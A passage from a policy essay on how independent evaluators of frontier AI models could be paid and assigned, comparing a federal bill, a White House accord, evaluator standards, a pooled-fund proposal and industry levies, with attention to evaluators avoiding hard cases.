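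The bill doesn't specify what happens if every IVO still refuses. An IVO that lacks biologists can subcontract the biological work to a specialist while remaining responsible for the whole assessment, so lacking that expertise is a less convincing excuse for refusing. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. Those reports could reveal a general shortage, but probably not that IVOs with spare staff were avoiding one difficult developer.

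The bill comes closest to compulsory assignment in its rules on repeat assessments. The department could require a developer to obtain another assessment, or require a licensed IVO to prepare one, to reproduce earlier findings or follow up an incident. Read literally, this would let the department order a particular IVO to do a particular job. But the bill doesn't specify who would pay, and the same IVO could do the repeat assessment.

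Brundage and colleagues point out that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must get independent outside evaluations unless they cannot find qualified assessors. If evaluators avoid a difficult model, its developer may therefore face less scrutiny without penalty.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the federal bill, argues that the bill makes use of specialists' expertise and competitive incentives. Competition could attract more evaluators, but because developers would choose their IVO, IVOs could compete by being lenient as well as by being good at hard cases. The department would have to detect which ones were being lenient.

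### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, but it has much less force than the state laws. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that it has no legal weight and lists only what companies "should" do. President Trump called it "morally binding".

Under the accord's four steps, each company should set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and create a board committee to receive the reports. As Infosecurity Magazine describes them, none of these steps covers the auditor's fee or whether the auditor can refuse work.

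In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a company that sells AI assessments asked who would audit the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable because the accord creates only one body to receive an auditor's report, and that body is a committee of the company that hired the auditor.

By early December, the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Several large companies looking for auditors at once will probably push fees up, but specialists can't train new staff in a few weeks. Big firms that can quickly supply people to check whether controls exist are likely to benefit. Testing whether those controls would stop a capable and deceptive model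 takes rarer skills.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. If Congress did that without adding rules on how evaluators are paid and assigned, it would create roughly the Illinois system.

### The evaluators' own standard

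Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. METR, SecureBio, Transluce, AVERI and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. SecureBio used the forum's AEF-1 standard to disclose how little time it had with OpenAI's Astra. The standard is voluntary, so it can't make a developer give more access or an evaluator accept a case. It mainly helps readers judge the conditions of an evaluation.

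Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, and his co-authors published guidance on conflicts of interest in 2025. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the guidance recommends that people recuse themselves from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold its shares.

This rule is sensible but could make hard cases harder to staff. Koivula and Tlaie note that some technical talent may come from AI companies, whose former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. If an evaluator has four people who can examine a model's internals and two of them hold shares in the model's developer, recusal leaves only two to do the work. The evaluator may then have an honest reason to decline the engagement, and a higher fee won't help unless the evaluator can find other experts.

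### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues give by far the most detailed payment plan. They argue that a company that can choose its evaluator will shop around for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Under their plan, different organisations would pay, choose and check evaluators.

An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for which kinds of work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money and assign the evaluations. Companies and IVOs could give technical advice but not vote. The model for collecting the money is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which by law charges listed companies for the cost of overseeing their auditors.

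Each AI company would pay an evaluation fee in advance. The administrator would set the fee using bands for the expected workload, based on the model family, any major changes, the access needed and the complexity of the assessment. Smaller companies could pay less. These bands are the closest any of the proposals comes to a difficulty score, but they determine what the company pays into the fund, while the evaluator's payment depends on its bid.

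An IVO would bid by submitting a plan stating the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needed. A committee would first reject plans that were technically inadequate or came from teams without the right skills or security, then compare the costs of the rest. If several IVOs qualified, the administrator could rotate the work among them or hold a competition.

The fund would pay the winner in stages, for example after collecting the data, after delivering evidence that others can inspect, and after submitting the final assessment. To be paid, the winner would need certified staff and would have to follow its approved plan or justify any changes. It couldn't earn more for a favourable verdict or for finding more failures. A well-supported finding that the evidence was insufficient would count as a valid result.

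The oversight body would review a sample of evaluations, some chosen at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to do more work at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new assignments. The fund would keep a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block this spending.

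The reserve makes back-checks much more likely to happen, since nobody has to find the money each time. Kalkar and colleagues don't say how large it should be. At Gujarat's rate of one in five, repeat tests would cost about a fifth of what the fund spends on evaluations, and incidents would add to that.

### Avoiding hard cases under the fund

The proposal doesn't require designated IVOs to bid, so they can avoid cases they dislike by not bidding. It doesn't specify whether an IVO can decline its turn when the work rotates. The administrator also has to consider each IVO's available capacity, which outsiders can't easily verify, so an IVO could avoid an awkward model by claiming to be busy.

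Bidding lets an evaluator name a price it would accept, but the administrator collects the fees before it sees the bids. Suppose the fee bands charge three companies $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000, and the lowest adequate bids are $180,000, $320,000 and $600,000. The fund would have collected $900,000 for work that costs $1.1 million. The administrator could cover the difference from elsewhere in the fund or leave the third evaluation undone. If it raised the top band the next year, companies would have a reason to argue that their models were simple.

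Bidding can also select the evaluator that most underestimated the work. Suppose a case will cost $450,000, and three equally good evaluators expect it to cost $350,000, $450,000 and $550,000. If each adds $50,000 for profit, the first wins with a bid of $400,000 and loses $50,000 if it does the job properly. Estimates probably vary most for hard cases, so this would happen most often with them. Experienced evaluators would learn to bid high or not bid at all. The administrator could share the cost of overruns, as in the menus of contracts described earlier, but that would weaken the evaluator's incentive to keep costs down.

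An evaluator could also bid for a hard case but propose an easy test plan. The committee's technical review is meant to prevent this, and Kalkar and colleagues say that price shouldn't be the only consideration. But the committee must judge the plan before anyone has tested the model, and a plan that reserves half the budget for following up strange results may look vague next to one that lists 20 established tests.

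Milestone pay makes the approved plan matter even more. An evaluator that completes a weak plan earns its full fee. If it notices something odd on the last day, it would have to investigate at its own expense unless it can get the scope and budget changed. The protected reserve could pay for this follow-up if the administrator could release the money within days.

Accepting inconclusive results improves on a bounty, but an evaluator could run a few standard tests, report that it couldn't settle the question, and collect the same fee as one that tried much harder. Someone therefore has to check that the attempt was serious. Kalkar and colleagues say the administrator shouldn't need to see the findings, so the oversight body would have to do the checking, and it would review only some of the evaluations.

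They also suggest hiding simulated cases among an evaluator's ordinary work to test its skill. This might catch careless evaluators, but the cases would have to be realistic, as with the planted flaws discussed earlier.

### Choosing the scope

Under other schemes, an evaluator could avoid hard work by choosing which risks to cover. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bill in Ohio would create voluntary licences for IVOs and let each one choose the risks it assesses. An IVO could build a good business assessing privacy risks and never test for deception. It is reasonable for one organisation to specialise like this, but if they all do, the public can learn very little from a licence about the risks that nobody chose.

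The federal bill, by contrast, requires attention to catastrophic risks, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that caused many separate suicides might fall outside this definition. Kalkar and colleagues object to this narrow focus and want evaluations to cover how organisations use AI, for example in schools or in hiring.

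*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) gives an example of an audit scope that was too narrow. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. Even a fully independent auditor, paid generously from a pooled fund, would have faced the same limit if it had audited only what the law required.

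### Levies, insurers and customers

Koivula and Tlaie propose a simpler way to raise money, in which each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. They calculated that a company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large listed American companies pay for financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period with one company.

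This levy grows as companies spend more, and no one has to argue about how difficult a model is to evaluate. A contribution of $10 million would pay for 20 evaluations at $500,000 each. But the plan doesn't specify how the fund would set assessors' fees. If it paid a flat fee, hard cases would still be unattractive to assessors, however much money the fund held. With voluntary contributions, a company could also leave the scheme after a critical report.

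Brundage and colleagues consider several ways to fund assessments. Insurers could pay, or a regulator could run a pool of funds. Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors could pay for the assessments they rely on. An industry body or independent organisation could collect a levy, and they think even a small levy might fund a large expansion of the field. These methods could also be combined.

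They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, because neither needs to keep the audited company happy. But insurers could avoid hard cases by refusing to cover them. Business customers would probably pay for tests of the ways they use a model themselves. A hospital might want to know how often a model gives unsafe medical advice, but has little reason to pay for research on whether the model would help someone attack a power grid.

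Brundage and colleagues recommend more research instead of any one of these options because evidence is lacking. This seems justified for a permanent national system, although a small trial of a pooled fund would supply some of the missing evidence. They are more confident about how to check quality, and recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also warn that a mandate covering too many companies could encourage auditors to churn out poor work.

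### Capture and forced assignment

A pooled fund removes the evaluator's dependence on one company, but the fund may still depend on a few companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, as a warning. Meta irrevocably gave the board's trust $130 million for an initial six years, and the trust, not Meta, employs the board's members. But the board still relies on Meta for further money. A legal duty to pay would make an AI fund more secure, as long as the companies couldn't persuade lawmakers to cut the fee.

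Politicians could also influence the fund. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the evaluators best suited to the work because of their ideological leanings, particularly their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. An administrator who shared this distrust could exclude some of the few people able to run the hardest tests, while one who shared the evaluators' views might give most of the money to the risks those evaluators worry about most. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms, disclosure and recusal for the committee that assigns work, and would consider keeping the oversight body outside government. In such a small field, though, committee members and bidders would often know each other.

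If nobody bids for a hard case, the administrator might want to force an evaluator to take it, but that evaluator might lack the right expertise, since AI evaluators are more specialised than Gujarat's auditors. If only two organisations are qualified to test for a hazard and one has a conflict of interest, the other has nobody to rotate with.

Kalkar and colleagues would address part of this problem by designating IVOs only for specific kinds of work and letting several combine their skills under one leader. A company could also challenge an assignment by documenting a conflict or a gap in qualifications. This right would protect the company from incompetent evaluators, but a company could also use it to delay the work if it feared a tough evaluator. The administrator would therefore need to settle challenges quickly.

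A less coercive approach would be to ask every IVO to reserve some time each year for cases that attract no bids. These cases would fall within the IVO's expertise, and the price would cover the cost of the work. If five IVOs each reserved 40 expert days, the administrator would have 200 days for difficult cases, and no IVO could claim to be fully booked. An IVO could still do this work badly, so the administrator should use part of the protected reserve to check it.
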